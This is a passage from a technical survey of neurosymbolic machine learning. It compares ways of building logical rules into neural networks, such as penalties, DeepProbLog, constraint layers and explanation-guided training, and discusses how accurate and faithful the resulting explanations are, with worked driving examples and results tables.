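The results partly support both sides. As Faronius and Dos Martires found, independence did no harm when the labels determined the concepts. When the labels did not, independent outputs were confidently wrong about half the time. No model could do much better than 50% accuracy there, but some could output lower confidence. Dropping independence was not enough for this, because the third network was as overconfident as the first until the loss changed too. The uniform loss, however, made concept predictions less accurate on the easier test.

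Negative examples are also hard to find when the rule is a general fact about the world. If a traffic light never shows red and green together, no photograph of a real one can show the rule being broken. Faronius and Dos Martires point out that in such cases the penalty usually accompanies an ordinary loss on labelled data, which can correct the bias. How well it does so presumably depends on how many concepts have labels.

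### Diffusion models

Predicting combinations directly becomes impossible with many concepts. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a diffusion model, which starts with every concept hidden and reveals them over several steps. Each step treats the remaining concepts as independent but takes the revealed ones into account. For the light in the glare, the model might reveal "red" in half of its attempts and then predict that green is off, and in the other half reveal "green" and then predict that red is off. The combinations have the right probabilities even though each step reduces computation by assuming independence.

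The diffusion model was tested on sums of handwritten digits, chosen so that the sums did not determine the digits. A network with independent outputs and a semantic loss got 99.6% of the sums right but only 43% of the digits, with a calibration error of 71 points. The diffusion model got 99.1% of the sums and 71% of the digits right, with a calibration error of 5 points.

The improvement was smaller on BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images with rules about which actions are allowed. The diffusion model scored 18.5 out of 100 for concepts, on a measure that combines missed concepts and false alarms, compared with 10.4 for DeepProbLog, a standard system with independent outputs. Its calibration error was 19 points, compared with 39 for DeepProbLog. An ensemble of independent networks did about as well as the diffusion model. A concept score below 20 is too low to make explanations that use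 those concepts reliable.

Diffusion models can also handle large problems. In one test, the model estimated how difficult each square of a 30 × 30 map was to cross, and a standard algorithm then computed the easiest route. The result was correct for 97.4% of the maps, compared with 93.7% for the best earlier method tested. The approach needs either a theory that compiles into a small circuit or an output that divides into separate parts, as a route divides into squares. It also runs the algorithm for every prediction, whereas a pure penalty applies only during training.

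### What the network retains after training

Penalties can work with very large theories if training uses only part of the theory at a time. Buffelli and Tsamoura trained networks to describe relationships between objects in photographs, using about a million rules such as "a horse does not drink an eye". For each image, they applied only the rules that the network's current predictions violated most. This improved the accuracy of existing networks by up to 33% and added no computation at prediction time. Buffelli and Tsamoura generated the rules automatically by forbidding every relationship missing from a general knowledge graph or, in a second version, from the training data. Both versions rely on the closed-world assumption, so they also penalise true relationships that nobody had recorded.

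A trained network may still violate the theory. Xu and colleagues measured how often this happened on two difficult tasks, with deliberately simple networks. One task was to mark the shortest path between two points on a small grid, and the other was to rank four kinds of sushi by a person's preferences.

| | Path, no penalty | Path, with penalty | Ranking, no penalty | Ranking, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
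| Output obeys the theory | 7.0% | 69.9% | 2.7% | 55.3% |
| Whole output correct | 5.6% | 28.5% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Individual labels correct | 85.9% | 83.1% | 75.8% | 72.4% |

The penalty made many more of the outputs valid, but 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings were still invalid, and many of the valid ones were wrong. The share of correct individual labels fell slightly, so a designer who looked only at that figure would conclude that the penalty had done harm. Larger networks and easier rules should produce fewer violations than these early experiments did. Raising λ does harm if one of the rules is false.

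A penalty can improve explanations mainly by making the concepts more accurate and keeping them from contradicting one another. The trained network does not store the rules in any form that a program could print, or record which rule affected a given output. A program can still check each output against K and list the rules it violates, but even if an output violates none, the rules may not have influenced it.

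Suppose a network trained with a penalty outputs "red light", "pedestrian" and "stop" side by side. It may give both "red light" and "stop" a high probability, which makes the explanation "red light, therefore stop" consistent with K. But it may have computed "stop" directly from the pixels, perhaps from the brake lights of the car in front. In the car with an inference layer, setting the red light's probability to zero lowered the probability of "stop" from 0.92 to 0.2. In this network, the same change would not affect "stop", because no later step uses the "red light" output.

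## Building the theory into the network's structure

A designer can make "stop" depend on "red light" by removing the direct path from pixels to action. The network then outputs only concepts, as in the car with an inference layer. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known system of this kind, a programming language in which designers write K as a logic program and neural networks supply the probabilities of some of its statements.

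### From concepts to an action

The sum that gave "stop" a probability of 0.92 has a general form, for a label y, an image x and concept assignments c:

P(y | x) = Σ_(c agrees with y under K) P(c | x)

This is enough if K determines the label. If K sometimes allows more than one label, the layer also rescales the results so they add up to 1. Under the one-way driving rule, for example, all four concept assignments agree with "stop", and one of them also agrees with "go". With probabilities of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, the sums are 1 for "stop" and 0.08 for "go", which become 0.93 and 0.07 after rescaling.

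As a logic program, the driving theory consists of two rules, "stop if there is a red light" and "stop if there is a pedestrian". DeepProbLog computes the probability of "stop" in four steps:

1. It collects every rule that could help to prove "stop", which here means both. Whenever a rule mentions a concept that a network supplies, it runs the network on the image and gets 0.9 for the red light and 0.2 for the pedestrian.
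2. It rewrites the rules as one formula, stop ⇔ (red light ∨ pedestrian). Each rule runs only one way, but the language treats "stop" as false unless some rule proves it, so the formula runs both ways.
3. It compiles the formula into a circuit whose alternatives do not overlap: either there is a red light, or there is no red light but there is a pedestrian. Adding up the original alternatives would count scenes with both twice and give 1.1.
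4. It evaluates the circuit from the bottom up: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

The explanation is a trace of these steps:

| Step | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Red light, 0.9 | Neural network |
| Rule | Stop if there is a red light | K |
| Action | Stop, 0.92 | Circuit |
| Other support | A pedestrian without a red light adds 0.02 | Network and K |

A user who disagrees with a concept can correct it and have the layer derive the action again. Marra and colleagues add that these corrections can serve as training data.

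A trace is harder to give when no single concept is probable. Suppose the extractor gives the red light and the pedestrian a probability of 0.4 each. The probability that at least one is present is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so the car stops. But a program that lists only the concepts above 0.5 would report "no red light, no pedestrian, therefore stop", which violates K. An accurate explanation would be "there is probably a red light or a pedestrian, therefore stop". Logic Tensor Networks avoid the contradiction by choosing the most probable concepts first and then the label that fits them best. Here they would choose "go", even though the probability of a reason to stop is 0.64.

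### What the structure adds to training

If an image has the label "stop", DeepProbLog trains the network to raise the 0.92, which is the same as lowering the semantic loss for that label. Marconato and colleagues note that the two methods have the same effect on an extractor trained to the optimum. Building K into the structure therefore changes how the system predicts and explains, but gives the extractor no further information about what a red light looks like.

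The structure does make the concepts reusable. Manhaeve and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. It learned faster and scored higher than an ordinary network that chose among the 19 possible sums. With a small change to the program, the system trained on single digits could add three-digit numbers, which the ordinary network could not. In another experiment, the program was a sorting algorithm that lacked one step, the decision whether to swap two neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of two numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 without error.

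The advantage in accuracy depends on the task. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, compared a reimplementation of DeepProbLog with an ordinary network on artificial tasks. DeepProbLog did better when the rules were moderately restrictive and the networks were small, though a deeper ordinary network largely caught up. The two did about equally well when the rules were very loose or very tight. But an ordinary network that predicts the label directly has no concepts to put in a trace, so a designer may prefer the inference layer even when it does not improve accuracy.

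### The cost of the sum

As with the semantic loss, there can be too many assignments to add up one by one, and a circuit often avoids this by sharing calculations between them. With 20 possible reasons to stop instead of two, there would be about a million assignments. A circuit could instead take the reasons one at a time (the first is present, or the first is absent and the second is present, and so on), using about 20 additions and 20 multiplications.

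Not every theory is this convenient. Marra and colleagues point out that the exact computation is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. In the worst case, the circuit grows exponentially with the size of the formula.

The way a designer writes the theory can greatly affect how many probabilities the program must compute. For adding two two-digit numbers, the obvious program computes one for each of the 199 possible sums, from 0 to 198. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) instead uses the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying, which requires only 22 probabilities: ten for each of the last two digits and two for the leading one. This program also gives a more detailed trace because it includes the carry, but few theories can be rewritten so conveniently.

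Other systems do not use a complete circuit. *DPNL* (2026) describes a search that fixes one concept at a time, like a satisfiability solver, and explores further only where necessary. For two four-digit numbers, which have 100 million possible readings, the exact version takes 6.1 seconds per example for the reasoning. A version that stops once the error is small enough takes 0.67 seconds, and one that stops at a time limit takes 0.27 seconds. Both stay within one percentage point of the exact version's accuracy.

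The version with an error limit got 90.6% of the sums right for two-digit numbers, 87.3% for three-digit numbers and 82.2% for four-digit numbers. Most of this decline probably comes from misread digits. If a sum is right only when every digit is read correctly, the network read close to 98% of the digits correctly in all three cases. Using the same reasoning, *NeSyCat Torch* (2026) calculates that a network reading 99% of digits correctly can get at most 0.99⁸, or 92%, of four-digit sums right, however good the inference is.

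Researchers now test much longer problems. *Casper* (2026) uses sums of up to 1,024 digits. Even a network that reads each digit with 99.9% accuracy would read all 1,024 correctly only about 36% of the time, so it makes sense that *Casper* scores consistency, meaning whether the predicted digits add up to the predicted sum, separately from accuracy.

Approximate training can handle even larger problems. Marra and colleagues cite work on protein design in which several thousand amino acids interact at once. They caution that an approximation can weaken the guarantees. It can also make explanations incomplete, since a system that considers only the most probable derivations may leave out a reason that contributed to the exact result.

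### Abductive learning

Abductive learning avoids the sum by working backwards from the known label. Marconato and colleagues describe the procedure as follows. The extractor first predicts its most probable concepts, c̄. A solver then looks for the closest assignment that gives the correct label y:

ĉ = the assignment c that minimises d(c̄, c), among those that entail y under K

Here d is a distance, such as the number of concepts that differ. The system then trains the extractor on ĉ as if a person had labelled the image that way, so ĉ is called a pseudo-label.

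Suppose an image has the label "stop", but the extractor assigns probability 0.4 to a red light and 0.1 to a pedestrian. The most probable concepts are then "no red light, no pedestrian", which entail "go". The solver can repair this by adding either a red light or a pedestrian. Each repair changes one concept, but a distance that takes the probabilities into account is smaller for the red light, so the pseudo-label becomes "red light, no pedestrian".

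If the image shows a pedestrian and no red light, both parts of the pseudo-label are wrong, and training on it makes the extractor more confident in its mistake. This can't happen with an image labelled "go", because only "no red light, no pedestrian" fits that label.

Abductive learning commits to one assignment, which takes less computation than summing over all of them, but Marconato and colleagues say it is more likely to get stuck in a poor solution. Marra and colleagues describe an intermediate method, EM-NeSy, that trains on the probability of each concept given the label. In the example, the probability of "stop" is 0.46, so these probabilities are 0.4/0.46 = 0.87 for the red light and 0.1/0.46 = 0.22 for the pedestrian. Training therefore raises the pedestrian's probability instead of lowering it.

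Neither method needs gradients through the reasoner during training, so a designer can use an existing solver and leave the theory in its original form. After training, an abductive system predicts one set of concepts and derives the label from it. Its traces therefore always match the concepts it reports, but it discards the extractor's uncertainty, as Logic Tensor Networks do when both concepts have probability 0.4.

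### Layers that rule out violations

Another group of methods keeps the network's outputs in parallel and adds a layer that makes them satisfy K. This suits tasks with many interdependent labels, such as ROAD-R.

In *CCN+*, Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues present a layer that enforces any set of propositional rules. Before training, it puts the outputs in a fixed order and turns each rule into an instruction for whichever of the rule's outputs comes last in that order. It also derives any further rules needed to ensure that early decisions never leave a later output without a valid value. For each prediction, it goes through the outputs in order and changes those that conflict with earlier ones.

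Suppose a network gives "red" a probability of 0.6 and "green" 0.9 for the same traffic light, and K forbids both at once. If "red" comes first, the layer keeps it and switches "green" off, even though "green" had the higher probability. If "green" comes first, the layer does the opposite. Either result satisfies the rule, so a consistency check cannot show which is correct.

A semantic probabilistic layer compares whole combinations instead. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, define the probability of a combination of labels y as

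P(y | x) = q(y | x) × c_K(x, y) / Z(x)

where q is the probability before the theory is applied, c_K is 1 if the combination satisfies K and 0 if it does not, and Z is the total probability of all the combinations that satisfy K. For the traffic light, with independent outputs, "green only" has probability 0.36, "red only" 0.06 and "neither" 0.04. "Both" has 0.54, which the layer removes. Dividing the rest by Z = 0.46 gives "green only" a probability of 0.78.

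This division also helps with the light in the glare, where the semantic loss rewarded false certainty. If red and green each have probability 0.5 and exactly one must be on, the layer gives "red only" and "green only" 0.5 each. The layer can also use a q that represents dependencies between outputs, such as a weighted mixture of several independent predictions. Both q and c_K are circuits, so the computation required again depends on how compactly the theory compiles.

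Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on maps from the computer game *Warcraft II*, where a network had to mark the cheapest route across a 12 × 12 grid:

| | Valid route | Whole route correct | Individual squares correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 56.9% | 55.0% | 97.7% |
| With semantic loss | 61.2% | 59.4% | 97.7% |
| With semantic probabilistic layer | 100% | 78.2% | 96.3% |

The layer made every route valid and many more of them correct, but about a fifth were still not optimal. The share of correct squares fell slightly because a wrong but valid route can differ from the right one in many places.

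Such layers can also correct a finished model. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package that reads the rules from a text file and adds the layer during or after training. With the layer in training, the score on ROAD-R rose from 0.288 to 0.303 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the predictions then satisfied the 243 rules, but a score of 0.303 means many were still wrong.

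The results for CCN+ itself are mixed. Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues found that it outperformed ordinary networks and the best earlier methods on 19 real datasets. Buleshnyi and colleagues tested it on artificial tasks with 15 yes-or-no outputs and randomly generated rules. They compared it with a solver that changes as few outputs as possible after prediction, and with a network that predicts the outputs one after another, taking the earlier ones into account, without being given the rules. The table shows the gain in accuracy over a plain network:

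| Training examples | CCN+ | Solver repair | One output after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +0.8% | +5.3% | +8.4% |
| 4,000 | −0.6% | +2.9% | +6.1% |
| 16,000 | −1.3% | +1.7% | +3.9% |

Rules that people write for real data are usually simpler than random ones, which may explain why CCN+ did better on the real datasets. The network that predicted one output after another had learned most of the rules from the examples. In a similar experiment, it violated them in 1.1% of cases, compared with 10.5% for the plain network. However, it does not guarantee that its outputs follow the rules, and Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding the solver to it.

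Designers can also write a rule directly into the weights. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) gives an example that also works for the driving rule. A unit adds up its inputs, subtracts 1, and switches on if the result is at least zero. If its inputs are "red light" and "pedestrian", each 0 or 1, it switches on exactly when at least one of them is present. The rule holds only as long as the weights keep these values, and systems such as KBANN then train the weights, which can change them.

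### When the layer changes an output

When a constraint layer changes an output, the theory is part of the reason for the result. In the example above, "not green" means that the network's score favored green but the layer had already accepted red. An accurate explanation would include both the rule and the original score. A user who sees only the final labels will assume that the network detected a red light and no green one.

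Even the original scores can be misleading if the layer was present during training. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) presents a predecessor of CCN+ with a loss that teaches the network when to rely on the rules. A network trained this way may give "ambulance" a high score and "vehicle" a low one, because the layer will raise "vehicle" anyway. The low score then doesn't indicate low confidence that the ambulance is a vehicle.

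A more serious problem arises when the layer covers both the reasons and the action. Take the network that computes "stop" directly from the brake lights of the car in front. Suppose it outputs 0.4 for a red light, 0.1 for a pedestrian and 0.95 for "stop". Its most probable combination is to stop with neither a red light nor a pedestrian, which the two-way rule forbids. A semantic probabilistic layer with independent outputs changes the probabilities as follows:

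| Red light | Pedestrian | Action | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | stop | 0.342 | 0.74 |
| no | yes | stop | 0.057 | 0.12 |
| yes | yes | stop | 0.038 | 0.08 |
| no | no | go | 0.027 | 0.06 |
| All combinations that violate K | | | 0.536 | 0 |

The probability of a red light rises from 0.4 to 0.82, and the system can report "red light, therefore stop". This explanation satisfies K, but it is circular because the layer raised the probability of a red light mainly in response to the network's existing prediction of "stop". This circularity cannot arise at prediction time in a system with an inference layer, because information flows only from the concepts to the action.

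In CCN+, the order of the outputs determines whether the same problem occurs. If "stop" comes first, the layer has to switch on "red light" or "pedestrian" to justify it. If the concepts come first, the layer switches "stop" off, and the explanation is no longer circular. But the car then drives on, because K has no rule about brake lights. Buleshnyi and colleagues ordered the outputs by the number of rules each appears in, which is reasonable for accuracy but doesn't take into account which outputs are supposed to explain which.

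A system can expose such cases by recording the scores before and after the correction and the rules that applied. In a semantic probabilistic layer, 1 − Z is the probability the layer removed, here 0.54. A high value may indicate an unusual image, a poorly trained network or a gap in the theory. Marra and colleagues note that a decision layer can reject outputs instead of repairing them, which would let the system pass those outputs to a person.

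### Choosing a method

The table below compares the methods, including the penalties from the semantic loss and fuzzy logic. The guarantees apply only to the formula K, not to the grounding of the concepts. "No" in the fourth column means only that training can run without concept labels.

| Method | Guarantee at test time | Main cost | Concept labels needed? | Explanation produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
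| Penalty during training | None | Evaluating the penalty, in training only | No, if the task has other labels | Concepts listed beside the output, with no derivation |
| Probabilistic predictor (DeepProbLog) | A label that K rules out for every possible concept assignment gets probability 0 | A sum or circuit, in training and prediction | No | Trace from concept probabilities through rules to the label |
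| Abductive learning | The label follows from the predicted concepts, if K determines it | A search for each training example | No | Trace from one definite set of concepts |
| Ordered constraint layer (CCN+) | All outputs satisfy K | Compiling the rules once, then a pass through the outputs | Yes, for outputs trained in the usual way | List of corrected outputs and the rules that changed them |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | All outputs satisfy K | A circuit, in training and prediction | Yes, in its standard form | Probabilities of whole combinations, before and after applying K |
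| Solver repair after prediction | All outputs satisfy K | A search for each invalid prediction | Yes, to train the network it repairs | List of the outputs that the solver changed |

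## Training a network's feature attributions to match expert knowledge

None of the methods above controls which parts of an image a network uses. An extractor might learn to predict "red light" from the brake lights of the car in front, and its predictions could still satisfy the driving rule. Explanation-guided learning penalises the network when its feature attributions fall on parts of the image that an expert has marked as irrelevant. The total loss is L_task + λL_exp, where L_exp measures how far the attributions differ from those experts expect.

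### Penalising reliance on irrelevant pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the input gradient as the attribution. It measures how quickly the output changes when a pixel becomes slightly brighter. For each training image, an expert can supply a mask A, which has the value 1 for pixels that should not matter and 0 for the rest. The penalty is

L_exp = Σ_n Σ_d [ A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd (Σ_k log ŷ_nk) ]²

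where x_nd is pixel d of image n and ŷ_nk is the probability that the network gives to class k. Only the marked pixels contribute. Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients at relevant pixels. Those gradients should be small whenever an image is far from the boundary between two classes, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked pixels, because experts' masks can be imprecise.

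Ross and colleagues first tried the method on tiny images of 5 × 5 pixels. In the first class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Images in the second class met neither condition. Either condition was enough to tell the classes apart, and the network learned the corner rule every time. When they penalised the gradients at the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead. This took masks marking the corners in about 1,000 images, or only 50 if every training batch included some of the masked images.

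A second test used handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly, but 55% of the test images. When there were no squares at all, it got 96% of the test images right. Penalising the gradients at the squares corrected the problem.

If nobody knows which pixels are irrelevant, a program can train one network, mark the pixels where its gradients are largest, train a second network that has to avoid those pixels, and repeat. On the tiny images, the first two networks learned the two rules and the third learned nothing useful. An expert could then choose between the first two.

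### A knowledge graph of building styles

Someone has to make a mask for each image, and the mask does not specify whether a feature should count for or against an answer. Ross and colleagues mention a medical model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients, because hospitals had given patients with asthma better care. Asthma is relevant to the risk, so a mask would have let the model use it without correcting the direction of its effect.

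A knowledge graph can supply the expected signs for all images at once. *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues, 2021) does this for photographs of historical buildings from MonuMAI, a citizen-science project in Granada. Art experts labelled the style in each of the dataset's 1,092 photographs and marked 4,583 architectural elements. The graph covers four styles and links each of 14 kinds of element to the styles it is typical of. For example, it links trefoil arches to Gothic, and portholes to both Renaissance and Baroque.

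The program turns the graph into a table with one entry for each element-style pair. The entry is +1 if the graph connects the two and −1 if it does not, which gives 17 positive entries and 39 negative ones. Under this closed-world reading, an element that nobody listed as typical of a style counts against that style.

Training repeats four steps:

1. A detector finds elements in each photograph and adds up its confidence for each kind.
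2. A small classifier learns to predict the style from these 14 numbers.
3. A method called SHAP computes how much each number contributed to each style. It averages the effect of including that number over all the orders in which the program could include them.
4. The program compares the signs of these contributions with the table, and increases the detector's loss where they disagree.

The last step, SHAP-Backprop, uses the formulas

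misattribution = max(0, −KG × S)
weight = 1 + misattribution

where KG is the table entry and S is the SHAP attribution. If the signs agree, the misattribution is zero and the loss keeps its ordinary weight of 1. An alternative version uses e raised to the power of the misattribution as the weight.

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues give the attributions for one photograph. Three of its elements have these values for the Renaissance style:

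| Element | Detector's total confidence | Attribution towards Renaissance | Graph | Misattribution | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trefoil arch | 0.2 | 0.04 | −1 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Rounded arch | 1.35 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Horseshoe arch | 0 | 0.08 | −1 | not counted | none |

The trefoil arch counts slightly in favour of Renaissance when it should count against it, so its loss rises by 4%. The horseshoe arch has a larger attribution with the wrong sign, but the program ignores it because the detector found no such arch. The calculation uses the photograph's correct style, so these weights apply only if the building is Renaissance. The program can apply the weight to the trefoil arch alone, or the largest weight in the photograph to every element detected there.

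The penalty applies to the detector, although the classifier determines how the arch affects the prediction. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues reason that wrong attributions can come from repeated detection errors, and they did not try penalising the classifier. If the building really has a trefoil arch, the extra weight only trains the detector to recognise it more reliably. The classifier receives no direct signal to stop treating the arch as evidence for Renaissance.

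They measured disagreement with the graph by counting, for each photograph, the links between elements and styles that the attributions implied but the graph lacked. A lower number is better:

| Training | Graph mismatch | Style accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.93 | 86.8% |
| 1 + misattribution, per element | 0.69 | 86.3% |
| Exponential, per element | 1.16 | 88.6% |
| 1 + misattribution, per photograph | 0.55 | 87.2% |
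| Exponential, per photograph | 1.09 | 88.6% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they date from 2021 and come from a 2015 detector design. One version of the penalty reduced the mismatch by about 40%, while both exponential versions increased it. The test set had about 220 photographs, so the highest and lowest accuracies differ by only about five photographs. Without the penalty, a different detector reached 90.4% accuracy and a mismatch of 0.86.

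The graph alone classified only 54.79% of the photographs correctly, when the program added up the confidence for each style's typical elements and chose the style with the highest total. One likely reason is that Renaissance and Baroque share portholes, lintelled doorways and rounded arches, which make up 43% of all the marked elements. The graph records only whether an element counts for or against a style, so the classifier has to learn from the photographs that a broken pediment is much stronger evidence than a doorway.

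On a second dataset, of animals, vehicles and household objects, the best version reduced the mismatch only from 0.45 to 0.42, and accuracy fell from 82.4% to 80.3%. The other three versions increased the mismatch. The dataset uses the single label "leg" for people, sheep and horses, so if the detector finds a sheep's leg in a picture of a person, the graph counts it as a correct reason for "person". A more detailed ontology could separate human legs from animal legs.

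### Correcting concepts instead of heat maps

A heat map shows where a network's attribution falls, but not which property of the object matters. To test this limitation, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, built CLEVR-Hans, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. In the version with three classes, a scene belongs to the first class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is grey in every training image of that class but has a random colour in the test images. A network that has learned "large cube" and one that has learned "grey cube" could therefore produce the same heat map, highlighting the cube. No mask can correct the second network, because the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels.

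Stammer and colleagues therefore split the system in two. The first part converts the image into a table of objects with their shape, size, colour, material and position. The second part predicts the class from this table, and an attribution method scores each entry. The explanation can then show that "grey" contributed to the prediction, and a user can mark it as irrelevant. In the experiments, a program simulated user feedback by supplying the true class rules or, for an ordinary image network, the outlines of the relevant objects.

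| Model | Validation, 3 classes (cube still grey) | Test, 3 classes | Test, 7 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 99.6% | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| Image network, corrected heat maps | 99.7% | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Concept table | 98.6% | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Concept table, corrected attributions | 100% | 91.3% | 95.0% |

With three classes, correcting the heat maps moved them onto the right objects but hardly changed the test accuracy. Correcting the attributions in the concept table raised the accuracy by almost ten percentage points. Since the test images break the link between class and colour, the gain is evidence that the system's behaviour changed along with its explanations. The experiment favoured the method because the first part of the system had already learned its concepts from labelled scenes and the simulated user knew the exact rules.

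A single correction can also cover every image. Stammer and colleagues tried the rule that grey should never matter for any class. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53% to 84%, but overall accuracy across the three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Because the classes are the same size, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. A designer who checked only the class with the known problem would have missed this loss, though the results varied considerably between runs.

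Users can also correct concepts inside an ordinary image network. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*, trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts such as "stripes" and "horse family" from a network's internal activity. They then used Logic Tensor Networks to score rules about these concepts. The network classified a quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes, as a zebra. They added the rule that a striped member of the horse family that is not black and white is not a zebra:

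∀x: equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) ∧ ¬bw(x) → ¬zebra(x)

Five rounds of retraining raised the rule's score from 0.09 to 0.94 and lowered the quagga's score for "zebra" to 0.08. Training could have satisfied the rule by making its premise false, but the network still recognised a striped member of the horse family, with a score of 0.97. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, a later account of the same example, notes that the concept classifiers only interpret the network, so the network behaves the same until someone retrains it. The example covers one animal and gives no accuracy for the network's other classes.

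### Changing the explanation without changing the behaviour

Ross and colleagues explicitly assume that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining the explanations should change the behaviour too. The main objection is that training may change only the explanations.

This could happen with gradients because they describe only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a unit inside the digit network outputs 0 when the brightness of the grey square is below 0.45 and 1 when it is above 0.55, and rises steadily in between. At a brightness of 0.2 or 0.8, the gradient through this unit is zero, so the penalty is also zero. But changing the brightness from 0.2 to 0.8 changes the unit's output from 0 to 1, which can change the predicted digit.

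Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested the objection on images in which they controlled every possible cue. They placed pictures of ten kinds of clothing on photographic backgrounds and trained networks to recognise each kind. Each training set of 20,000 images also contained one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the images. In the main test set the shortcut was random, so a network that relied on it would do badly.

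The experts' knowledge was a mask showing the outline of the clothing. Dembinsky and colleagues compared four ways of using it:

| Objective | What training penalises | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | The share of the attribution outside the clothing | Attributions |
| Alignment | 1 minus the cosine similarity between the attribution map and the mask | Attributions |
| Sufficiency | Errors on a copy of the image that shows only the clothing | Training images |
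| Uncertainty | Confident predictions on a copy with the clothing covered | Training images |

The two attribution penalties increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised test accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on images of the clothing alone (the sufficiency objective) changed the attributions less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, while covering the clothing rarely helped.

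To measure more directly what the networks relied on, Dembinsky and colleagues then compared each network's accuracy on images with only the clothing and images with only the shortcut. The sufficiency objective shifted the networks towards the clothing most reliably, especially when the shortcut was a patch or a strongly correlated background. The attribution penalties had smaller and less consistent effects. Attributions moved onto the clothing mainly in explanations based on gradients, which training had penalised, and less in those from methods that cover parts of the image and record how the output changes.

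In one experiment by Dembinsky and colleagues, the patch matched the clothing in 95% of the training images, and the network was trained with all four objectives together. The network became more accurate and relied more on the clothing, and its attributions moved onto the clothing. But the explanations did worse than before on a common test of faithfulness, which alters the pixels with the highest attributions first. They conclude that the explanations had moved further towards the clothing than the network's behaviour had. The original explanations were more faithful because they pointed to the patch, which the network was using.

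The objection is therefore largely right for attribution penalties on pixels, although they had some effect on behaviour. The results might differ with other settings. The invariance penalty was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss, whereas Ross and colleagues recommend keeping the two similar in size. Dembinsky and colleagues reply that even small penalties shifted the attributions, and that larger ones added little. Their experiments also used only one kind of attribution during training, and the shortcuts were artificial.

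Editing the images worked less well for the colour cast, because the clothing keeps the cast when it is cut out. The grey cube in CLEVR-Hans poses the same difficulty, but there, correcting attributions in a table of concepts did change the behaviour. The table may have helped because it lists colour and shape separately, so the correction could apply to the colour alone.

### Methods that report gains in both

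Some recent methods reportedly improve both accuracy and attributions. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents ALIGN, which needs no expert masks. A second network learns a mask for each image such that the classifier is confident when given only the marked region and unsure when given only the rest. The classifier is then trained to match its attributions to this mask, and training alternates between the two networks.

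ALIGN was more accurate than six other methods on six of eight image collections. Hong and colleagues also measured how well the highlighted region alone supports the prediction, and how much the prediction worsens without it. ALIGN was best in seven of the 16 comparisons on these measures. When they trained on one collection and tested on another, ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods in eight of 12 cases, but in one case it was 17 points behind the best. The evidence that ALIGN improves accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves explanations.

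The quality of the masks affected accuracy. When Hong and colleagues used masks from a general-purpose segmentation program instead of their own, accuracy on one collection was 77.7%, compared with 80.3% without any guidance. Their own masks may still not make explanations agree with a theory, because the second network learns to mark whatever makes the classifier confident. If the classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, the mask may include the grass, and the attributions will match that mask.

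Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, do use masks or boxes that people have drawn around the relevant objects. Their method divides an image into 50 regions and searches for a small set S that supports the prediction, using the score

F(S) = p(y | only S) + 1 − p(y | everything except S)

where p is the probability of the correct class y. If the most important region lies outside the object, training reduces that region's score. It also penalises any further support from less important regions outside the object. Since the score depends on what the network predicts when parts of the image are missing, this penalty acts on behaviour more directly than a penalty on gradients does.

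Chen and colleagues tested three networks on two datasets, with three runs each. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary training in all six combinations. They also trained networks on edited images, using the same masks but no attribution penalty. The averages over the six combinations are:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.2% |
| Gradient penalty from Ross and colleagues | 66.9% |
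| Background removed at random | 67.6% |
| Background replaced with one from another image | 67.4% |
| Method of Chen and colleagues | 68.6% |

Removing or replacing the background provided more than two thirds of the improvement, and one of these simpler methods was the most accurate in three of the six combinations. A designer who already has masks should therefore try editing the training images first and use the result as the baseline for any attribution penalty.

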